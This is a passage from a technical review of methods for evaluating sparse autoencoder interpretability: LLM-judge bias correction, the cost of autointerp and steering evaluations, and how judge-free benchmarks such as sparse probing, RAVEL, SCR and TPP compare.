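| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 0.04 | ±0.12 |
| Human labels alone | 0.04 | ±0.09 |
| PPI++ | 0.04 | ±0.07 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise here than using the human labels alone. PPI++ makes better use of the labels, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found it more precise than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no verdicts. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled sample and the data being evaluated, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

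A few hundred labels can therefore remove the bias, but they are too few to decide a close comparison. PPI++ would need about 650 labels per dictionary to reduce the margin to 0.04. It also doesn't always work well with a poor judge. In Fiedler's biology example, it put the right model ahead, but by about 0.15 instead of 0.048.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an example in which a judge favours long answers. A student labels 15 random items from each of two conditions without knowing which condition an item came from. The student doesn't need to know about the judge's bias, but the sample must be random and the labels must be good. More verdicts from the same judge can't replace these labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone can't separate an item's quality from the judge's preference for some other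 property of the item.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that correction can save at most half of the human labels when a judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates. This limit may well apply when the same model writes and grades the descriptions, as in SAEBench.

### Why people aren't a perfect standard

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct, but people make mistakes even on simple tasks. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that paid online workers were wrong about 13% of the time when asked whether images contained clear concepts such as a lizard.

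An error rate like this is especially harmful for rare concepts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard. A worker who is wrong 13% of the time will find about 9 of them but will also report lizards in about 129 of the other 990, so about 94% of the reported lizards will be false. A majority vote of three workers would cut the error rate to about 5% if their mistakes were independent, but more than four fifths of the reported lizards would still be false. Most SAE features are rare too, so human labels on randomly chosen text would have the same problem.

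Researchers often show people only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this tests only whether the concept is present when the neuron is active. People never see the inputs where the concept is present but the neuron is inactive, so a description that is far too broad can pass.

The choice of features also makes agreement look better than it would be on a whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.9 for autointerp scores, partly to select features that are easier to assess. Jin and colleagues took their 30 features from two SAE designs whose average scores were above 0.9. Paulo and Belrose's sample included more of the difficult cases, as people scored below 30% on about one in seven of its 56 features. Its correlation of 0.85 is therefore better evidence that a judge can tell clear features from obscure ones.

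## What the evaluations cost

Scoring 1,000 features with SAEBench's autointerp test costs about a dollar in API fees, which the model's provider charges for each token sent to or written by the model. Training the SAE usually costs more. Human checking and tests in which the studied model has to write a lot of text both cost far more per feature than the autointerp test.

### The parts of the bill

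An evaluation has up to five costs: recording the activations, the explainer's calls, the scorer's or generator's calls, running any generated text through the studied model, and human checks. For one dictionary, the total is

$$C=A+N R\,(E+kS+M)+Hw$$

Here $A$ is the cost of recording activations, $N$ is the number of features and $R$ is the number of times each is scored. For each feature, $E$ is the price of the explainer's call, $k$ is the number of scorer or generator calls, $S$ is the price of each, and $M$ is the cost of running new text through the model. People supply $H$ labels at a price of $w$ each. A call that reads $T_{\text{in}}$ tokens and writes $T_{\text{out}}$ tokens costs

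$$p_{\text{in}}T_{\text{in}}+p_{\text{out}}T_{\text{out}}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the provider's prices per token.

One pass over the text records the activations of every feature, so $A$ hardly grows with $N$. $A$ also doesn't grow with $R$ if the repeats draw their examples from the same stored activations.

### Simulation and the tests that replaced it

The idea that these evaluations are expensive goes back to simulation. Paulo and colleagues explain that simulating hundreds of examples per feature would cost a lot, so researchers used a small mix of top-activating and random passages, although this biases the score. EleutherAI counted the tokens for each step and worked out the price per million features in July 2024:

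| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing one description | 963 | 30 | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing, five passages | 778 | 12 | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation, five passages | 24,075 | 1,598 | $4,700 | $96,000 |

Simulation costs about 38 times as much as detection with either model. Including the cost of the description, which both methods need, lowers the ratio to 17. Switching the judge from Claude to GPT-4o mini cuts the combined cost of description and detection by a factor of 21, a slightly larger saving than switching from simulation to detection.

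Five passages are too few for a precise score. With 200 passages per feature, as in some of Paulo and colleagues' experiments, simulating 1,000 features at these prices would cost $188 with GPT-4o mini and $3,840 with Claude. Detection would cost $5 and $102 with the same two models, respectively.

Detection could be cheaper still, because 725 of the 778 tokens in each prompt are the same for every feature. A researcher who puts more passages into each call pays for this shared text less often. SAEBench, for example, puts all fourteen test windows into one call.

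### What researchers paid for SAEBench scores

Chanin spent about $30 on API fees for the autointerp part of the reseed study, which had 20 runs (four SAEs with five seeds each) of 1,000 features. If the $30 also paid for the second version of the test, which kept the same features in every run, it covered 40 runs. Each run therefore cost about $0.75 to $1.50, or roughly a tenth of a cent per feature.

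This is higher than an estimate from the token counts. SAEBench's 29 windows contain 609 tokens per feature, and with instructions the two calls should use roughly 2,000 input tokens and 60 output tokens. At $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, 1,000 features would cost about $0.34. These prices roughly reproduce EleutherAI's figures for GPT-4o mini. Longer prompts, failed calls and trial runs could explain the difference, but Chanin gives only the total.

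The computing time is also modest. Wang and colleagues report 8 to 12 minutes per SAE on two A800 GPUs, depending on the language model. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is $0.67 to $1.00. The test took about as long (nine minutes) on a single RTX 3090, a much slower consumer card, so computation probably accounts for little of the time. Chanin found that most of autointerp's running time is spent waiting for OpenAI's servers. Researchers can save money by storing the activations, releasing the GPU and then sending many requests at once.

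Training SAEs costs more than evaluating them. Chanin's SAEs took about 3 or 12 hours each on an H100 GPU, which would cost $7.50 or $30 at the same assumed rate. Wang and colleagues trained 30 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B in 17 hours on their two GPUs. That is an average of 34 minutes each, compared with 8 minutes for the autointerp test.

### Steering scores cost much more

Wang and colleagues also used the AxBench benchmark to measure how well each SAE's features steer the model. For each feature, the model answered five instructions with the feature turned up to each of six strengths, then five more instructions at the best strength. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer separately for how well it expressed the feature's concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. Each feature therefore required at least 35 answers and 105 ratings.

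Judge fees came to about $5 per SAE for 100 features, or 5 cents per feature. This is 33 to 67 times the price of an autointerp score in Chanin's study. For all 90 SAEs, the fees were about $450.

Computing time cost much more. Each SAE took 15 to 23 hours, depending on the language model, and all 90 took about 1,620 hours in total. If every run occupied both GPUs, the computing would cost about $8,100 at the assumed rate, 18 times the judge fees. The runs needed only 10 to 36 gigabytes of memory, so several could probably have shared a GPU.

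The expense of steering may also have made the interpretability scores less precise. Wang and colleagues ran the autointerp test on 1,000 features per SAE, but averaged only the scores of the 100 randomly chosen features that they also used for steering. Averaging all 1,000 scores would have added no cost. Given the noise Chanin measured, averaging 100 features instead of 1,000 raises the standard error from about 0.004 to 0.013. This extra noise may have weakened the rank correlation of 0.30 that Wang and colleagues found between interpretability and steering.

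### An estimate for feature sensitivity

Tian and colleagues print the full prompt for their feature sensitivity test, which makes it possible to estimate the price. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini reads about 450 tokens of instructions and fifteen snippets of 21 tokens. With the markers and separators, this comes to roughly 1,000 tokens. It writes eleven short texts, or about 400 tokens. OpenAI's launch prices for this model in 2025 were $0.40 per million tokens read and $1.60 per million written, so one feature costs

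$$\frac{1000\times0.40+400\times1.60}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx\$0.00104$$

The texts the model writes account for about 60% of this. With other prices, the estimate changes in proportion.

Tian and colleagues sampled 2,500 features from each of 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, 72,500 in total. Querying all of them would cost about $75. About 68,300 had enough activating examples, and only about 23,100 of those stayed active on their own shortened snippets. Both filters use recorded activations, and neither requires a language model to generate text. Applying them before sending any queries would cut the cost to about $24.

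The paper reports average sensitivity for the 112 SAEBench dictionaries both before and after the second filter, which suggests that the researchers queried some features they later excluded. The filter excluded about 40,000 of the 113,000 features, and querying them would have cost about $42 out of $117. If the column is mislabelled, as its values suggest, the researchers may never have run those queries.

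Filtering does more harm to precision, because it left an average of only 485 of the 2,500 features sampled from each million-feature dictionary, compared with 1,144 from each 65,000-feature one. To keep 1,144 from each million-feature dictionary too, the researchers would have had to sample about 5,900. The extra queries would have cost only about $0.70 per dictionary if the filters were applied first.

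Running the generated texts through the studied model takes little compute. Ten texts of about 25 tokens for each of 72,500 features total about 18 million tokens. A model with 2.6 billion parameters needs about 5.2 billion arithmetic operations per token, or $9.4\times10^{16}$ in total. At an effective speed of $2\times10^{14}$ operations per second, a plausible figure for an H100, this takes about eight minutes.

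Human checking costs far more per item. If comparing one text with a feature's known examples takes a minute and the annotator's time is worth $30 an hour, each comparison costs 50 cents, nearly 500 times the price of one feature's query. At that rate, the 102 comparisons in the blinded study by Tian and colleagues would have cost $51, about twice the API bill for the Gemma Scope features that passed the filters.

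### How to spend a fixed budget

The best use of a budget depends on whether the researcher wants to compare dictionaries or choose features. If $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance between features and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance between repeated scores of one feature, the variance of a dictionary's mean is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s})=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{NR}$$

A budget of 10,000 scores fixes $NR$, the number of features times the number of scores per feature, so it also fixes the second term. The first term shrinks only when $N$ grows, so scoring each feature once gives the most precise mean.

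Chanin's results imply a total variance of about 0.016 for single scores. A crude estimate from the same data attributes half of this to differences between features and half to variation between repeated scores of the same feature. On these assumptions, scoring 10,000 features once gives a standard error of 0.0013 for the mean, but each feature's score has a reliability of only 0.50. Scoring 1,000 features ten times each raises the standard error to 0.0030 and the reliability to 0.91.

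Neither plan corrects a judge that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose that a researcher has $200 to compare two dictionaries and then pick features from the better one. An autointerp score costs $0.0015, and a stronger judge costs twenty times as much. A person can take the scorer's test for one feature in two minutes, which costs $1. One sensible allocation would be:

| Purpose | What to buy | Cost | Precision |
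|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the means | 5,000 features per dictionary, scored once | $15 | Gap known to ±0.005 |
| Choose features | Four new scores for each of the 500 best in one dictionary | $3 | Reliability of at most about 0.8 |
| Check the judge | 500 features per dictionary, rescored by the stronger judge | $30 | Change in the gap known to ±0.012 |
| Check with people | 76 features per dictionary | $152 | Change in the gap known to ±0.03 |

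The last two margins are based on the assumptions that both scorers see the same descriptions and windows, and that the difference between their scores varies across features with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about one and a half verdicts in fourteen. When choosing features, the researcher should ignore the first score, because some of the 500 qualified by luck. The reliability of scores among those 500 is probably below 0.8, since features that all scored well the first time tend to differ less from one another.

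Suppose the first dictionary leads by 0.03. That lead is six times the margin of error from sampling features, so scoring more features would add almost nothing. But people have checked too few features to rule out a judge bias of the same size. Halving the margin of error on that bias would take four times as many human tests and cost about $600. Checking the weaker judge against the stronger one would cost less, but both may make the same mistakes.

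For a researcher comparing SAE designs, scoring more checkpoints and training runs is a better use of money than scoring thousands more features at a single checkpoint, because scores also vary between training runs and, even more, between checkpoints. Scoring ten checkpoints of each of two SAEs, with 1,000 features per checkpoint, would cost $30 in total. Retraining each design from a new seed would cost another $7.50 to $30 per SAE at the assumed GPU price.

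If model prices per token fell by a factor of ten, the first three items in the table would cost about $5 instead of $48, but the human tests would still cost $152. The stronger judge could then score all 10,000 features for $30 instead of $300, so there would be little reason to use the weaker one for the main comparison.

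## Comparison with benchmarks that use no language-model judge

Most of SAEBench's measures need no language-model judge, because labelled data or the studied model supplies the right answers. Chanin's audit compares autointerp with several of these measures. Autointerp scores are about as repeatable as those of the better measures, but autointerp is worse than the best of them at distinguishing similar SAEs. Two of the judge-free measures have more serious faults than autointerp.

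### How the judge-free benchmarks work

Reconstruction error is the first term of an SAE's training loss, averaged over many activation vectors. A related score, loss recovered, measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original vector:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

$H^*$ is the model's prediction error with the reconstruction, $H_{\text{orig}}$ is its error with the original vector, and $H_0$ is its error with zeros in place of the vector. These scores measure how much information the SAE loses, which a description score does not measure. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could in theory reconstruct every vector perfectly and still give no insight.

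Sparse probing starts from a concept instead of a feature. For example, given biographies labelled "nurse" or "not nurse", the program picks the $k$ features whose average activations differ most between the two groups. It then trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on those features alone and reports its accuracy on new texts. SAEBench uses 35 such tasks from five datasets. A dictionary with no nurse feature, or one whose nurse feature misses half of all nurses, will do badly on this task but could still get a high autointerp score.

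*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the source of a larger variant, sae-probes, which has 113 yes-or-no datasets, including front-page headlines and places in Manhattan, and tunes each classifier on held-out training data. Kantamneni and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers directly on the activation vectors. The SAE classifier scored highest on validation data for only 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding it to the available methods slightly lowered average test performance. It also gave no overall advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. A high sae-probes score can therefore show that one SAE is better than another without showing that either is worth using for classification.

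The other three benchmarks edit features and measure the effect. *RAVEL* (2024) tests whether an edit can change one fact about something and leave its other facts alone. In SAEBench's version, the program copies some of the feature values for "Tokyo" into "Paris" and lets the model continue the text. Ideally, the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, the isolation score how often the others stay the same, and the disentanglement score is the average of the two. (Chanin's appendix swaps the last two names, but the audit's numbers fit this definition.)

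Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training data might contain only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender instead of profession. The program sets the $N$ features most associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on balanced data:

$$\text{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

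$A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the accuracies before and after the edit, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. The program removes the $N$ features most relevant to class $i$ and records the drop in accuracy $D_{ij}$ of the classifier for class $j$:

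$$\text{TPP}=\operatorname{mean}_{i=j}D_{ij}-\operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}D_{ij}$$

If removing the nurse features costs the nurse classifier 0.10 and the others 0.02 on average, the nurse class contributes 0.08.

RAVEL, SCR and TPP all depend on the decoder. When Chanin shuffled a decoder, RAVEL's disentanglement score fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and the SCR score fell from 0.208 to about zero. The scores for both forms of sparse probing hardly changed, and neither did the autointerp score.

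### How well each benchmark separates SAEs

Chanin's first set of SAEs, the four very different ones, consisted of BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with either 50 or 100 active features per token. Each had one training run of 1.5 billion tokens, with scores at 27 checkpoints after the start. If $x_{v,t}$ is the score of SAE $v$ at checkpoint $t$, and $q_v(t)$ is a quadratic curve fitted to that SAE's scores, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

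$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\text{SD}_v\big(\operatorname{mean}_t x_{v,t}\big)}{\text{SD}_{\text{pooled}}\big(x_{v,t}-q_v(t)\big)}$$

The calculation leaves out the first 100 million tokens. Subtracting the curve removes steady progress during training, so the denominator contains only the jitter between checkpoints.

The second set consisted of Matryoshka SAEs for the same layer. A Matryoshka SAE has nested dictionaries of several sizes that are trained together. The set had four variants, with three training seeds each, that differed only in how many sizes each training step used.

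In the table, the ranges cover different values of $k$ or $N$, and the reseed variation is the CV on the 65,000-feature Gemma Scope dictionary.

| Benchmark | Reseed variation | SNR, four different SAEs | Variance due to variant | During training | Run time per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Not reported | 14.2 | 0.39 | Improves | 5–15 min |
| sae-probes | 0.1–0.2% | 5.4–6.6 | 0.14–0.27 | Improves | 5–15 min |
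| Sparse probing | 0.3–1.2% | 1.8–4.2 | 0.05–0.15 | Improves | 20–40 min |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.2% | 2.6 | 0.25 | Improves | 20–40 min |
| Autointerp | 0.5% | 1.8 | 0.16 | Improves | Mostly waiting for OpenAI |
| SCR | 3–6% | 1.5–3.9 | 0.03–0.15 | Mostly gets worse | 20–40 min |
| TPP | 3–39% | 1.1–3.9 | 0.03–0.17 | Improves at small $N$, gets worse at large $N$ | 20–40 min |

Run times depend heavily on the setup. Karvonen and colleagues measured 2 to 6 minutes for TPP, sparse probing and SCR on a consumer graphics card, after a 5-to-22-minute setup that later SAEs can reuse. RAVEL took 45 minutes, five times as long as autointerp.

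Autointerp combines a low reseed variation with a low SNR because its scores differ little between SAEs.

Chanin's comparison of an SNR below 2 to a coin flip is too harsh, at least for SAEs this different. Suppose that the SAEs' true scores and the jitter both follow normal distributions. The chance that one checkpoint from each of two SAEs puts them in the right order is then

$$P=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arctan(\text{SNR})}{\pi}$$

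This gives 84% for autointerp, about 95% for sae-probes and 98% for reconstruction error. Choosing the best of four SAEs is harder than ordering two.

The similar SAEs are a harder test. In about 2% of simulations of pure noise, the variants accounted for more than 0.10 of the variance, and in less than 0.1% they accounted for more than 0.20. Chanin therefore treats autointerp's share of 0.16 as weak evidence of a real difference. Only seven of the 34 scores in the audit exceeded 0.20: four reconstruction measures, sae-probes with $k=1$ and $k=5$, and RAVEL disentanglement.

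These simulations treat every checkpoint as independent, but checkpoints from the same training run share that run's random effects. A stricter test compares the variation between variants with the variation between training seeds. For autointerp, variants account for a 0.16 share of the variation and seeds for 0.11, while for RAVEL disentanglement the shares are 0.25 and 0.26. Rankings from different seeds also agreed more for autointerp, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, than for RAVEL disentanglement, with 0.20. The correlation for sae-probes with $k=1$ or $k=5$ was also 0.67. Autointerp may therefore distinguish similar SAEs better than its share of 0.16 suggests, provided researchers average over many checkpoints. At their usual setting of $N=10$, SCR and TPP each ranked a different variant first for each of the three seeds.

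All of these figures are rough. Three seeds are the minimum for splitting the variance among variants, seeds and checkpoints, and the second set's training runs used only 300 million tokens. The first set had only one run per SAE, so some of the differences between its designs may be due to chance. The share of variance assigned to checkpoints also includes steady improvement during training, which makes the variant's share look smaller for any measure that improves.

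Reconstruction error has a high SNR, so it separates SAEs clearly, but not necessarily by how useful their features are. SAE training directly optimizes this quantity, and an SAE with 100 active features per token can reconstruct better than one with 50 simply because it uses more features.

The benchmarks often rank the SAEs differently. Among scores with an SNR of at least 1, the average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.44 for the four different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Even sparse probing with $k=1$ and $k=10$ ranked the similar SAEs in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4.

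Another problem with SCR and TPP is that more training can lower the score. With $N=10$, SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens on the two BatchTopK SAEs. TPP fell on all four SAEs when $N$ was 50 or more. Chanin concludes that the benchmarks are at fault. Training may instead spread a concept over more features, so that removing a fixed number of them removes less of the concept. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why SCR falls as most dictionaries get wider. Deciding between these explanations requires SAEs of known quality.

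### Benchmarks with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replace the language model with a program that generates artificial activation vectors. It has 16,384 known features, each with a random direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions, and adds up the active ones:

$$x=\sum_i c_i d_i+b$$

Only about 34 of the strengths $c_i$ are nonzero at a time, and $b$ is a constant. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees, where a specific feature can be active only when the more general one above it is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

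When the features are known, researchers can measure an SAE's quality directly. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs the SAE's directions one-to-one with known directions and averages the pairs' cosine similarities. The F1 score treats each SAE feature as a detector for its closest known feature and penalises both misses and false alarms.

These measures show that reconstruction quality can be misleading. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and F1 but reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose active features one at a time, reconstructed best but scored poorly on both measures. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the known directions overlap more, matching pursuit's reconstruction improved further while its MCC and F1 fell. No SAE had an F1 above about 0.88, whereas classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974.

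Chanin then adapted three of the judge-free benchmarks to this artificial data and applied them to 35 SAEs. The table shows each benchmark's rank correlation with MCC on tasks about features that the SAEs could be expected to learn:

| Benchmark | Fewest features used | Intermediate | Most features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing ($k=1,4,16$) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR ($N=10,100,500$) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
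| TPP ($N=10,100,500$) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Sparse probing tracks quality reasonably well, although its scores bunch near the maximum. SCR tracks quality only when it removes a small number of features. Even in that setting, a perfect dictionary made from the known features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This makes it harder to argue that falling SCR scores show that training makes SAEs worse. TPP with $N=10$ was unrelated to quality on features the SAEs could learn, but had a correlation of 0.42 with quality on features they weren't expected to learn.

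Chanin also tried three altered versions of the artificial data, in which SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Chanin treats this as further evidence against SCR, but each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs. With five SAEs, the rank correlation between two unrelated scores has a standard deviation of about 0.5.

Judge-free benchmarks have no prompt, but they still have arbitrary settings, such as batch size. In a test with 39 SAEs, including a few controls, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.79 when the SCR classifier was trained on batches of 16 examples and 0.54 with batches of 64.

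Autointerp can't be checked this way because it needs text to describe, and RAVEL can't because it needs a language model whose answers can change. As a result, no one has shown that autointerp scores rise with an SAE's true quality, only that they are reproducible and improve during training.

An SAE that passes the synthetic test may still fail on a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many features a language model has and how they relate to one another, and every feature in their data is a single direction. They present the benchmark as a minimum test, since an SAE that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed on a language model.

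### Whether interpretable SAEs are more useful

The rank correlation of 0.30 that Wang and colleagues found between interpretability and steering is Kendall's coefficient, which is based on pairs of SAEs. Ignoring ties, it is

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 0.30 means that the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The 95% interval is 0.16 to 0.42.

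The relationship varied with sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, 0.18 with 160 or 320, and −0.22 with 520. The average over the six sparsity levels was 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Each level had only 15 SAEs, spread over three language models, so differences between the models may explain some of this variation.

Part of the steering score is the judge's rating of how well each answer expresses the feature's concept. That concept appears to come from the automated description. If so, a poor description could lower both the steering score and the interpretability score, making interpretability look more useful than it is. Noise in the two scores would make it look less useful.

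Wang and colleagues then selected features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score for Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, on a scale from 0 to 2. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage improvement in steering score was −0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. They concluded that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the most effective features.

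That conclusion doesn't follow from a percentage improvement. An SAE that goes from 0.10 to 0.30 improves by 200%, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.40 improves by only 100% but still steers better. The more interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher scores, which puts them at a disadvantage in this comparison. A more relevant test would correlate interpretability with the steering score after selection.

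Steering is only one possible use of SAEs, and their value for it is still disputed. The AxBench paper reports that simple baselines steer better than SAEs, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform those baselines.

Interpretability scores can also improve with little change in probing accuracy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests letting the main direction of variation in the activations bypass the SAE. On Pythia-1.4B, this raised the interpretability AUC of the most important features from 0.551 to 0.732, while average probing accuracy over four tasks changed by less than one percentage point. The interpretability gain shrank from 0.181 to 0.074 when the explainer and scorer models swapped roles.

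### Every feature or a list of concepts

The main argument for judge-based scores is that they don't require a list of concepts. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised benchmarks cover only concepts with reliable labels, and therefore only a fraction of each dictionary. Even sae-probes, with five features for each of 113 datasets, uses at most 565 features, less than 1% of a 65,000-feature dictionary. Autointerp normally tests only 1,000 features, or about 1.5%, but it draws them at random, so their average score estimates the average for all active features in the dictionary. Results for the features that sae-probes selects are weak evidence about the rest. Benchmarks based on known concepts also can't credit an SAE for finding a concept that nobody thought to label, and finding such concepts is a large part of the reason for training SAEs.

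Task-based benchmarks have right answers that don't depend on how well another model writes or applies a description. They can also test whether an SAE is better than a simpler method at a specific job. However, they need a studied model that represents the concepts well. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka's lead on SCR disappeared on the small model Pythia-160M, and they suspect that this model represents concepts such as professions only weakly.

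The choice of benchmark can decide which dictionary wins, even when noise isn't a problem. These are Chanin's five-run averages for two Gemma Scope dictionaries from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Benchmark | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Autointerp | 0.820 | 0.839 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.696 | 0.706 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.806 | 0.800 |
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.871 | 0.852 |
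| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.287 | 0.174 |

Every gap is larger than reseed noise would explain, so more runs wouldn't remove the disagreement. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar pattern across many SAEs: autointerp scores generally improved in wider dictionaries, while SCR scores got worse for most designs. One likely reason is that a wider dictionary splits broad concepts into narrower features, which are easier to describe individually but harder to remove as a group. The larger dictionary would then be better for reading individual features, and the smaller one for removing a concept by editing ten features.
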